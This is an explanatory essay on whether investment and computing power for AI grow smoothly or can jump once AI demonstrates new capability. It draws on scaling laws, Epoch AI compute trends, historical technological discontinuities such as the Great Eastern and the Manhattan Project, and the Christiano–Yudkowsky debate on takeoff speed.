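# Whether AI investment and computing power keep growing smoothly once AI has shown what it can do

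## The argument that AI progress is smooth because its inputs are

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from what goes into it. Developers make AI more capable by spending things on it: money, computing power, researchers' work and, increasingly, research that AI systems do themselves. These are its inputs. The best measured of them, the computing power behind the largest models, has grown at a fairly constant rate since about 2010, and many forecasters expect capability to climb steadily for that reason. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

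1. Capability depends smoothly on inputs, so that a little more input gives a little more capability.
2. Inputs grow on steady trends.
3. Therefore capability will grow steadily.

A critic might dispute the first premise, that capability rises smoothly with inputs, by looking for a threshold at which a slightly larger model suddenly does something new. Disputing the second premise, that inputs grow smoothly, requires no such threshold. Even if capability rises smoothly with inputs, it could shoot up if spending on AI rose tenfold in a year, or stall if spending collapsed.

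*Continuity assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a function with a true step in it from one that is just steep enough to look like a step from far away. Money and chips always take some time to arrive, so a jump in inputs will always be the steep kind, and whether it counts as a break from smooth growth depends on how far it departs from the earlier trend. One common measure of that departure is years of past progress. Single advances worth more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*.

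### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. During a training run, computers pass text through the model and, after each batch, nudge the parameters so that its predictions of the next word improve slightly. A run can last months, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the growth in length for leading language models at about 1.4 times a year since 2020. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute. Much of what anyone outside the companies knows about these quantities comes from its databases.)

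The size of a training run is measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At peak speed, a single H100 would need nine and a half years to do the computation used to train GPT-3, and Colossus 2 would need a little over three minutes. No real run reaches peak speed, but the comparison gives an idea of how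 much computing power has grown in six years.

The first premise rests on scaling laws. Researchers score a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text (perplexity is the same thing on another scale), and a scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that links the loss to the resources used in training. In its simplest form

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and a and b are constants. Suppose b is 0.05. Then ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and it does so whether the run grows from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Developers can therefore predict roughly what a bigger run will buy before they pay for it.

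But the law covers less than the premise requires. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Growth in training compute has not sped up to match. Premise 1 therefore seems safest when developers use the same training method at growing scale.

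Algorithmic progress also lets developers get the same performance from less computing. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance had been falling about threefold a year. He gave the example of the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019.

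Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one number, the FLOP used in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

The shares of progress due to larger scale and to better algorithms are less settled. Epoch AI credited about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale. A later essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, attributes most progress, perhaps 60 or 80 percent, to algorithms. If the later guess is closer to the truth, a forecast based only on FLOP leaves out the larger input.

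### The trend in training compute

Still, the evidence for steady growth is best for FLOP. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Compute for models that ranked among the ten largest at their release grew faster, at 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Language models started with less compute, caught up with the rest of the field around mid-2020, and then their compute grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI summarizes the overall growth as four to five times a year.

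As a check, the institute projected the trend forward from GPT-3 in May 2020 and calculated the sizes it implied for two later record-holders, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Trend at 4× a year | Trend at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10²⁵ | 1×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5×10²⁵ | 4×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁵ |

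This is a good fit, but Epoch AI chose the growth rate with both models already in its data. Using only models from before GPT-3, it gets growth of between about 3 and 7 times a year, and projections from those two rates differ about twentyfold by the end of 2023. A forecast made in advance gives the trend better support. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of the next few years in which the best model of 2024 took 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Filan noticed that Epoch AI had since given the same figure for Gemini Ultra, though Sevilla warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of five.

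The latest estimate is about the same. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold), or doubled every 5.2 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

The word "known" matters, because companies now publish little about their runs. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, and finds this roughly in line with the long trend. Then in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*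 (2026) that this surprised many people in the field. Replying to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a reader, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out that the Mythos and Fable models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

So the size of the largest training run may well still be following its trend. But if some frontier models were trained in runs less than a fifth the size of Grok 4's, that trend predicts capability less reliably than it did when GPT-3 came out.

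### Why the growth has been so even

Three factors multiply to give the size of the largest training run:

training compute = money spent on chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects future runs from this product. In its central case, compute grows 4.6-fold a year and investment in the largest run grows about threefold. Investment therefore accounts for roughly 70 percent of compute growth on a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to increased spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) spreads the price of hardware over its useful life and finds that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

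Compute has therefore grown evenly mostly because people have chosen to increase spending evenly. Sevilla told Filan that the question of why they do so keeps him awake at night, and offered two guesses. The first is that large runs can go badly wrong, so developers prefer to scale up in stages and learn from each. The second is that next year's algorithms and chips will get more out of the same money, so a developer that commits everything today may lose to one that starts later. The advantage of starting later also limits how long a run should last. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, after which run length, the third factor in the product, can no longer contribute to growth in compute.

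Both of Sevilla's guesses are about decisions, which people change in response to news. A company that waits because it loses little by waiting may stop once it believes a rival is close to something enormously valuable.

Part of the straight-line trend in computing power may itself be a reaction to what AI had just shown it could do. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth was faster before 2018 because early experiments were small next to the computing power already available. On this account, developers saw that deep learning gave good results at larger scale and rushed to use more of that power, until further growth required large dedicated clusters.

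### An early objection to the second premise

The disagreement over steady inputs became explicit in the comments under *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tries to estimate how often technologies advance in jumps. The post finds a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and, after some adjustments, estimates roughly a 30 percent chance of a large and robust one for AI. The estimate was that high partly because GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity for language models.

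One commenter argued against expecting a discontinuity, using OpenAI as an example. OpenAI had seen that language models improve according to a scaling law, and it built a larger model to test whether the law would keep holding, which it did. The commenter argued that when better results come from putting more resources into a known law, any discontinuity has to come from the resources. Observers can model spending in advance, unlike a technical breakthrough, and the commenter thought they could see that a jump in spending is unlikely.

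A second commenter in the thread replied that several of the historical discontinuities in AI Impacts' own collection had come from jumps in resources. The commenter added that Ajeya Cotra, in her well-known 2020 forecast of when the computing power for transformative AI would become affordable, mostly assumed that investment would not jump and gave little argument for it. The commenter also could not recall any analysis of whether some major actor was secretly running a Manhattan Project for AI, or might be open to one.

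The first commenter granted that Cotra makes no explicit argument, and supplied one. A five-year American Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. At the growth rate reported in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, the ordinary trend would cover that gap in slightly under four years. By AI Impacts' standards, a jump of that size is not a large discontinuity.

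This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the pace of growth. Growing by a factor of 10,000 in under four years requires more than tenfold growth a year. At the fivefold rate that Epoch AI reports today, the same project would put AI 5.7 years ahead of trend. That is still less than ten years, but ten years is a demanding test, and a government or company with plans for the next five would take little comfort from the difference. Another commenter in the thread made the related complaint that later analysts can make almost anything look continuous on some graph, and said it would be more useful to ask whether events moved too fast for the people who had to make decisions about them.

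The first commenter was also fairly confident that AI investment would not jump in the near future. This prediction held up well for the largest training runs, as the table above shows, but less well for chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023, a surge that Epoch AI says followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 the rate has been about 2.5-fold a year, which Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You describe in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* as a doubling every nine months.

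### Exogenous trends and endogenous inputs

The commenters disagreed about whether AI spending is what economists call an exogenous trend or an endogenous input. A forecast treats spending as exogenous if it assumes the same growth whatever AI can do, such as spending tripling every year. Spending is endogenous if its growth depends on the capability AI has already reached. This creates a feedback loop in which inputs raise capability, and capability changes how much people put in next.

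Forecasters who make the two-premise argument usually leave out this feedback loop. Epoch AI's 2025 projections partly include it. The median scenario extends the historical trend to a $200 billion training cluster in 2030. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress makes investment level off at $30 billion. In the aggressive one, investors become convinced that widespread automation is imminent, and the largest cluster reaches $1 trillion. The 2030 figure therefore varies more than thirtyfold depending on what AI can do, but Epoch AI sets each path in advance, and the projections don't determine when investors would switch from one to another.

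The inputs to AI progress can grow smoothly even if they depend on that progress. Epoch AI notes that AI revenue has recently grown at about the same pace as investment, and if investors put in more as the returns come in, this feedback can produce a trend as smooth as one driven by outside factors. But investment could jump if investors misjudge AI for years and then change their minds together. A forecaster cannot tell which of these situations holds from a smooth past trend alone.

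The scaling laws do not settle the matter either, since they relate capability to inputs, and funders decide how large those inputs are. It remains open whether money, chips or research labour could surge once AI has shown what it can do, or fall once it has disappointed. It is also unclear how many years of ordinary progress such a shock would add or remove if capability kept following its inputs as smoothly as before.

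## Three ways an input can jump, with historical cases

Suppose the largest training run has been growing 4.5-fold a year, and a developer then does one ten times larger than that trend predicts. If growth continues at 4.5-fold a year from there, the input has jumped in level, and AI stays a fixed number of years ahead of the old trend. If growth instead speeds up to tenfold a year and remains there, the growth rate has changed. The change isn't visible on the day it happens, but the lead over the old trend widens every year. A developer can also enlarge its biggest training run by taking existing chips from other uses. This reallocation can happen fast because no new chips have to be made, but it is limited by the number of chips that already exist.

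Computing power for AI has had at least one lasting change in its growth rate. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute behind prominent AI systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and then about every 3.4 months. One year of growth at the later rate equals about seven years at the earlier rate. Two years after the change, compute was about twelve years ahead of the old trend, although no single system had jumped that far.

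The same analysis contains some evidence that inputs grow steadily. AI has gone through booms and collapses (the collapses are called "AI winters"), but OpenAI saw little sign of them in half a century of compute figures. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI only aimed to get the figures from before 2012 right to within an order of magnitude, so budgets could have halved or tripled without a visible effect on the data.

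OpenAI also noted that most neural-network computing in 2018 went to inference, which means running finished models for users, and that companies could switch those chips to training if the incentive was strong enough. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the projection behind a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, separates growth in the number of chips from reallocation. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so the company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year. By December 2027, the company's computing power is projected to have grown 40-fold, with a factor of about ten from the larger stock and about four from the larger share, which can't keep growing indefinitely.

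### Why a jump in spending becomes a bend in the chip stock

Spending is a flow, measured in dollars a year. The chips available for training are a stock, made up of all the chips companies have bought and not yet scrapped. Spending can double suddenly, but that only makes the stock of chips grow faster.

When chip purchases jump suddenly, the total stock of chips rises more gradually. Suppose purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace for AI chips. If companies bought 100 units this year, they bought 40 last year and 16 the year before, and the stock from all years is about 167. On trend, they buy 250 units next year and the stock reaches 417. If they suddenly double their spending and buy 500 instead, purchases are at twice their trend level from the first day, but the stock starts the year at 167 and ends it at 667, or 1.6 times its trend level. If purchases stay at twice their trend,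 the stock is 1.8 times its trend level a year later and keeps approaching double.

The doubling would therefore appear as a jump in a chart of yearly purchases, but only as a steeper slope in a chart of the stock. The slope changes sharply here only because most of the stock is new. In an industry where purchases grow 10 percent a year, the stock is eleven times as large as a year's purchases, and the same doubling would leave the stock 9 percent above trend after a year.

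This may be one reason why the 2023 surge in chip sales is hard to spot in the record of the largest training runs.

### Measuring a jump in years

How far ahead of schedule does a jump put AI? If an input normally grows by a factor g each year, then after T years it has grown by g multiplied by itself T times. Setting that equal to the size of the jump, k, and solving for T gives

T = ln(k) / ln(g)

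where ln is the natural logarithm. T is the number of years ahead of trend. Because of the logarithms, a jump a hundred times as large as the trend predicts is worth only twice as many years as a tenfold one.

The $1 trillion Manhattan Project from the forum exchange, a 10,000-fold jump, is worth a very different number of years on different trends.

| Trend | Growth per year | Tenfold jump | 10,000-fold jump |
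|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5× | 0.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Training compute, 2010–2024 (Epoch AI, middle of its range) | 4.5× | 1.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Cost of training, since 2016 (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.4× | 2.6 years | 10.5 years |

The commenter who expected a small jump used the trend in the top row, which had already ended. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when a doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser (2022) also concluded in *AI and Compute* that developers could not sustain the 2018 rate for long.

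The cost trend is a better comparison, since the shock is in dollars. It shows how unusual the spending would be, although the answer is unstable, because Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which would cut the 10.5 years to 7.4. It is the wrong comparison for capability because chips get cheaper and training runs get longer, so developers would be training models with 10,000 times the compute well before they were spending 10,000 times the money. The best of the three figures for capability is 6.1 years, the time the ordinary trend in training compute would take to reach the same level. That figure assumes that 10,000 times the money buys 10,000 times the compute, which is generous. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and ordinary progress covers the gap in about 3.5 years, but the rate of algorithmic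 progress is much less certain.

The size of the jump is out of date too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. A $1 trillion project spread over five years would spend $200 billion a year, five times as much as Anthropic's current rate. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so a project that looked fantastical in the forum thread would now put the company only 1.2 years ahead of its own trend. The jump in the largest training run could be bigger, because not all of Anthropic's current spending goes into one run.

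### What caused the great jumps of the past

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, has made the largest collection of historical jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) describes the method. Researchers collected technologies that someone suspected had advanced suddenly, found data on some measure of each, and compared every new record with an extrapolation of the earlier ones. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, a hundred years of progress at the old rate have happened in five, and AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of 95 years. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly falls outside it.

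*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends (38 by a later count in the same post) and identifies ten robust events that each equalled more than a century of past progress. Grace describes the circumstances of these events but often leaves the cause open, so the last column below is a judgement.

| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
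| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Spending |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Spending |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 | Spending on an unusual goal |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Range threshold |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, with heavy spending |
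| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Range threshold |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

The *Great Eastern* is the clearest case of a jump that happened because someone paid for it. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its owners never found enough customers to fill it and ran it at a loss for years, then sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. Nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

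A fivefold jump in ship size equals 400 years of growth only because ships had been growing so slowly, by about 0.4 percent a year. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so the same jump would equal only thirteen months of growth. It would take a 3.4-million-fold jump to equal ten years of growth, and a jump of about 10⁶⁵-fold to equal a century. So a list of century-long jumps could never include one in AI computing power, however suddenly spending rose.

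The pyramids are a similar case on a larger scale, though Grace does not investigate what prompted them. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 meters. Then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 meters, and within about a century the Egyptians had built four more record-breakers. The last was 146.5 meters tall, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Rulers willing to devote enormous amounts of labor and stone seem a likely cause, but builders may also have learned something new, since Djoser was the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt.

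The Paris Gun is a case in which the buyer's goal changed. The German army used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away. It threw shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. It was a poor weapon with a small payload, intended mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

Money mattered much less for the transatlantic flight. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't improve the record time across the ocean until one could fly the whole way, some 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first airplane of 1903 could already do about 30 miles an hour, the average speed that the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. By the time airplanes had the range, in 1919, they were four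 times as fast as the best liner. A newspaper had offered a large cash prize for the crossing, which may well have affected the date, but the jump was so large because airplanes kept getting faster before they had the range to cross. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. An unpowered object has to be launched at very high speed to land on the other side of an ocean, so the first missile to get across was bound to beat the record by a wide margin.

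Money also affected when the transatlantic telegraph arrived. The first working cable failed in 1858 after about a month, and the public lost confidence in the scheme. Its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough capital for another attempt until 1864, and the next working cable came in 1866. Investors' loss of confidence caused most of the eight-year gap, even though a cable would have carried short messages vastly faster than a ship at any time in that period.

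### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the favorite comparison for a sudden government push on AI, and its budget did grow rapidly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, scientists began to worry about a German bomb in 1939, and President Roosevelt tentatively approved developing an American one in January 1942 and gave final approval to build it that December. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At that rate, the original estimate would have covered about six weeks. The project cost $2.2 billion in total from 1942 to 1946, and its spending peaked at 0.4 percent of American GDP in a single year.

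Monthly spending and staff on the Manhattan Project both peaked around 1944 and fell rapidly after the autumn of 1945, according to a chart in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 and puts spending up to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. That leaves only about $300 million for 1946, so 1944 is much more plausible.

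Yearly spending, a flow, therefore rose and fell in a single pulse, while the factories, a stock, remained. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80 percent of the money went on the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium, and only 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In a separate breakdown, 73 percent of spending was for plant, probably construction and large one-off purchases, and the rest was for running it. Spending was close to its height a year before the first test explosion in July 1945, because the project had to build the plants and then produce enough material for a bomb.

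The spending affected when the atomic bomb arrived and who had it, but not how far it jumped ahead of earlier explosives. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* traces that leap to the move from chemical to nuclear reactions. No budget could have bought it before physicists discovered fission. With a tenth of the money, the bomb would have come later, but still thousands of years ahead of the trend. As Wellerstein points out, German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to an industrial program.

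The first nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in energy per dollar. AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were more cost-effective than ordinary explosives, although the evidence is weak. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, argues in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

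The size of the project's jump also depends on how much of the economy one includes. It was a huge jump in level for explosives research, but a small reallocation within the American war effort. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the cost of the bomb at about $20 billion up to August 1945, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $3.3 trillion for the whole war. A government already spending on that scale can make one project enormous without changing its total budget much.

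### AlphaGo as a jump in spending on one problem

The nearest example of this in AI is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very abruptly, takes it as evidence for sudden progress. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his reasoning that the program broke the trend in Go even though it contained only a small amount of innovation compared with earlier AI.

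Shulman's more mundane explanation is that DeepMind enormously increased the money going into Go software. This fits Yudkowsky's observation rather well. If the technology was mostly old but the results were new, something else must have changed, and the budget is an obvious candidate. Shulman had also bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol, partly because of the earlier trend and DeepMind's spending, so at least one observer could anticipate this jump. The explanation would be more convincing with figures for what DeepMind and earlier teams spent, which Shulman does not give. It would also help to know whether AlphaGo improved smoothly as DeepMind put more into it.

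For Go, this was a jump in level. For AI as a whole it was closer to a reallocation, since a company that already had plenty of researchers and chips assigned some of them to a board game. The jump was possible because hardly anyone had been spending serious money on Go. AI Impacts sets aside jumps in measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might shoot up if a rich person took an interest. Go was less neglected than that, but the same principle applies. Several companies already spend billions on the largest AI models, so a newcomer would find it far harder to outspend everyone a hundredfold. That would be easier in a narrow use of AI that the big developers have ignored.

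### How far the historical cases can be trusted

AI Impacts chose its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. About a third of them had at least one jump that was both large and robust, and the group treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The sample of 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities* is less selective but relies more on one person's impressions. A commenter on that post found eight technologies on both lists. The post had rated seven of them as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three using data.

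The size of a jump also depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships, assuming steady or exponential growth. But warship growth had been accelerating, and extrapolating that acceleration reduces the jump from 400 years of earlier progress to 11 or 13. Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

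Grace observes that sharp changes in a trend's growth rate tend to coincide with jumps, which matters a good deal for AI if this is right. Fifteen of the trends had such a change, and in fourteen of them one coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. In a case like that, the size of the jump, measured in years ahead of trend, badly understates the progress that follows. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the records stopped rising after the two jumps that look most like the work of a lavish patron, the pyramids and the *Great Eastern*. Perhaps a jump leads to faster growth when it opens up something new, and to stagnation when someone has merely paid for an early record, but two cases are weak evidence.

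Grace also found that records for the size of objects, such as ships and buildings, had more than five discontinuities each, compared with about two for the average trend. The largest training run is a similar record, since a determined buyer can raise it by paying for a larger run. The two trends that measured AI capabilities, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years' progress.

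But the trends track heights, speeds and temperatures rather than inputs, so the evidence for money's role has to come from the history behind each one. Even for the Manhattan Project, whose budget is well documented, Grace can only say that the spending was "presumably" a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research.

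## Whether investors anticipate capability or react to it

The *Great Eastern* and AlphaGo both got far ahead of their trends because one buyer spent what nobody else had thought worth spending. AI as a whole can get ahead of its trend this way only if most investors are underestimating it. If they foresee what AI will be able to do, they will already have paid for much of it, and a new result won't change their plans very much. But one impressive result could trigger several years' worth of extra spending if most investors are waiting for proof of what AI can do.

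Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, debated this at length in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021. The debate was over an essay Christiano had published in 2018, and its subject was "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to far beyond human abilities. Much of their disagreement was about what investors would do beforehand.

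### Christiano: profits draw money in early

Christiano's argument has roughly four steps:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI system, someone can build a slightly weaker one for somewhat less money.
2. The weaker system is already very valuable.
3. Many well-funded companies are looking for valuable things to build, and they spend in proportion to the returns they expect.
4. Therefore companies will already be spending enormous sums when the extremely powerful system comes within reach, and nobody will be able to outspend them all by a large factor.

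Christiano gives the example of a project that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half the money would have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. So someone would almost certainly have built that one first. Spending that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, which is the recent growth rate of Anthropic's spending on compute. Christiano's argument is therefore compatible with very fast growth, as long as each new record follows spending that was nearly as large.

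Christiano's 2018 post *Arguments about fast takeoff* predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year, because weaker AI will already have changed the world radically. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected the total to reach trillions before AI became overwhelming. He thought AI revenues would probably also be in the trillions by then, but that investors would put in most of the money in the hope of later profits, as the value of AI companies soared. In this account investors anticipate capability, because they see weaker systems earning money and bet on stronger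 ones.

He also said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion over all previous years to $1 trillion in a single year. If spending had been tripling annually, about $67 billion of that $100 billion would have been spent in the latest year. Spending would then grow fifteenfold the next year instead of threefold, putting it about a year and a half ahead of trend. That lead is tiny by the standards of technological history, but it would still show that investors had not been paying attention.

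Like Shulman, Christiano attributes the jump in Go programs' strength to new money in a neglected field. Programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took about five. After correcting for factors such as the extra computing power AlphaZero used during play, Christiano's best guess was that it was ten years ahead of trend. He does not expect such a jump in an industry that has already invested trillions.

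### Yudkowsky: boards wait for an exciting result

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker system usually comes first, but he doubts that it prompts people to spend. In his example, a company's board sees an exciting result and decides to spend $100 million scaling the system up. An earlier system may have contained nearly all the same technology without exciting anyone. Historians could later cite that system as proof that progress was gradual, which would be true of the technology but not of the spending.

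On this view, spending jumps once AI passes some threshold of capability. Yudkowsky compares this to the September 11 attacks, arguing that a small plane flown into a building a year earlier would not have produced a response one-tenth as large. Elsewhere in the debate, he imagines a team giving a promising system ten or a hundred times more computing power. If a developer made the largest training run a hundred times larger in one step, its computing power would be about three years ahead of a trend of 4.5-fold growth a year.

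He also questions whether weaker systems will earn much. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would add little value. If regulation and slow-moving companies keep useful AI out of most of the economy, investors won't see the profits that are supposed to attract them.

Growth in AI revenue has made this objection much weaker. In 2021, someone who expected an abrupt takeoff might reasonably have guessed that AI would be earning anywhere from $10 million a year, for a team of ten people, to $10 trillion just before it, with equal weight on each factor of ten. Large general-purpose AI systems probably earned around $1 billion in 2023, which rules out the bottom third of those guesses. They have long since passed $10 billion, which rules out the bottom half. AI revenue has also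 grown about as fast as investment lately, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

Yudkowsky's objection about where the money goes is harder to dismiss. Companies could spend enormous sums on AI while neglecting the approach that turns out to matter, and someone could then spend $1 billion on that approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. The Wright brothers did not outspend everyone working on transport, nor did DeepMind outspend the software industry, but hardly anyone else was trying to build the same thing in the same way. Christiano's conclusion depends on investors having already found the right approach, and Yudkowsky thinks Christiano gives no good reason to expect this.

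The crowded field that Christiano expects could even make such a jump easier. Chips bought to train one kind of model can usually train another, so a company that discovers a neglected method could test it at large scale without raising new money. Total spending on AI would stay on trend even as spending on that method rose a hundredfold. In the 2010s, someone would have had to buy the chips before a company could test a similar discovery at that scale.

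The two also disagreed about how far ahead investors generally look. Yudkowsky argued that financial markets reacted late to Covid-19 and to the American mortgage crisis, although they have far more participants than AI does and are much easier to enter. He added that markets were falling the week of the debate over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, which he had been reading about for several weeks. Christiano replied that the market had dropped only 1.5 percent in a few days, after falling 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky granted that movements of that size are close to noise and said he had meant the wilder swings around Evergrande itself. The Evergrande example doesn't help either of them much. Covid-19 is better evidence for Yudkowsky, since the information was public and the stakes were huge.

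Yudkowsky's view is hard to test, as Christiano complained, because it allows for almost any pattern of spending before the decisive jump. Asked about Codex, OpenAI's programming model, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if most programmers were using it in two. Christiano's prediction of fast growth with no great leaps is easier to refute. A good record of such growth supports his prediction, but less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky never said the jump had to come early.

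Christiano conceded that he thinks an abrupt takeoff is very likely if people refuse for some time to use AI to speed up AI research, or are prevented from doing so, and then one day become willing. By the same reasoning, if investors hold back for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, the gap between what they spend and what they could profitably spend keeps growing until they change their minds.

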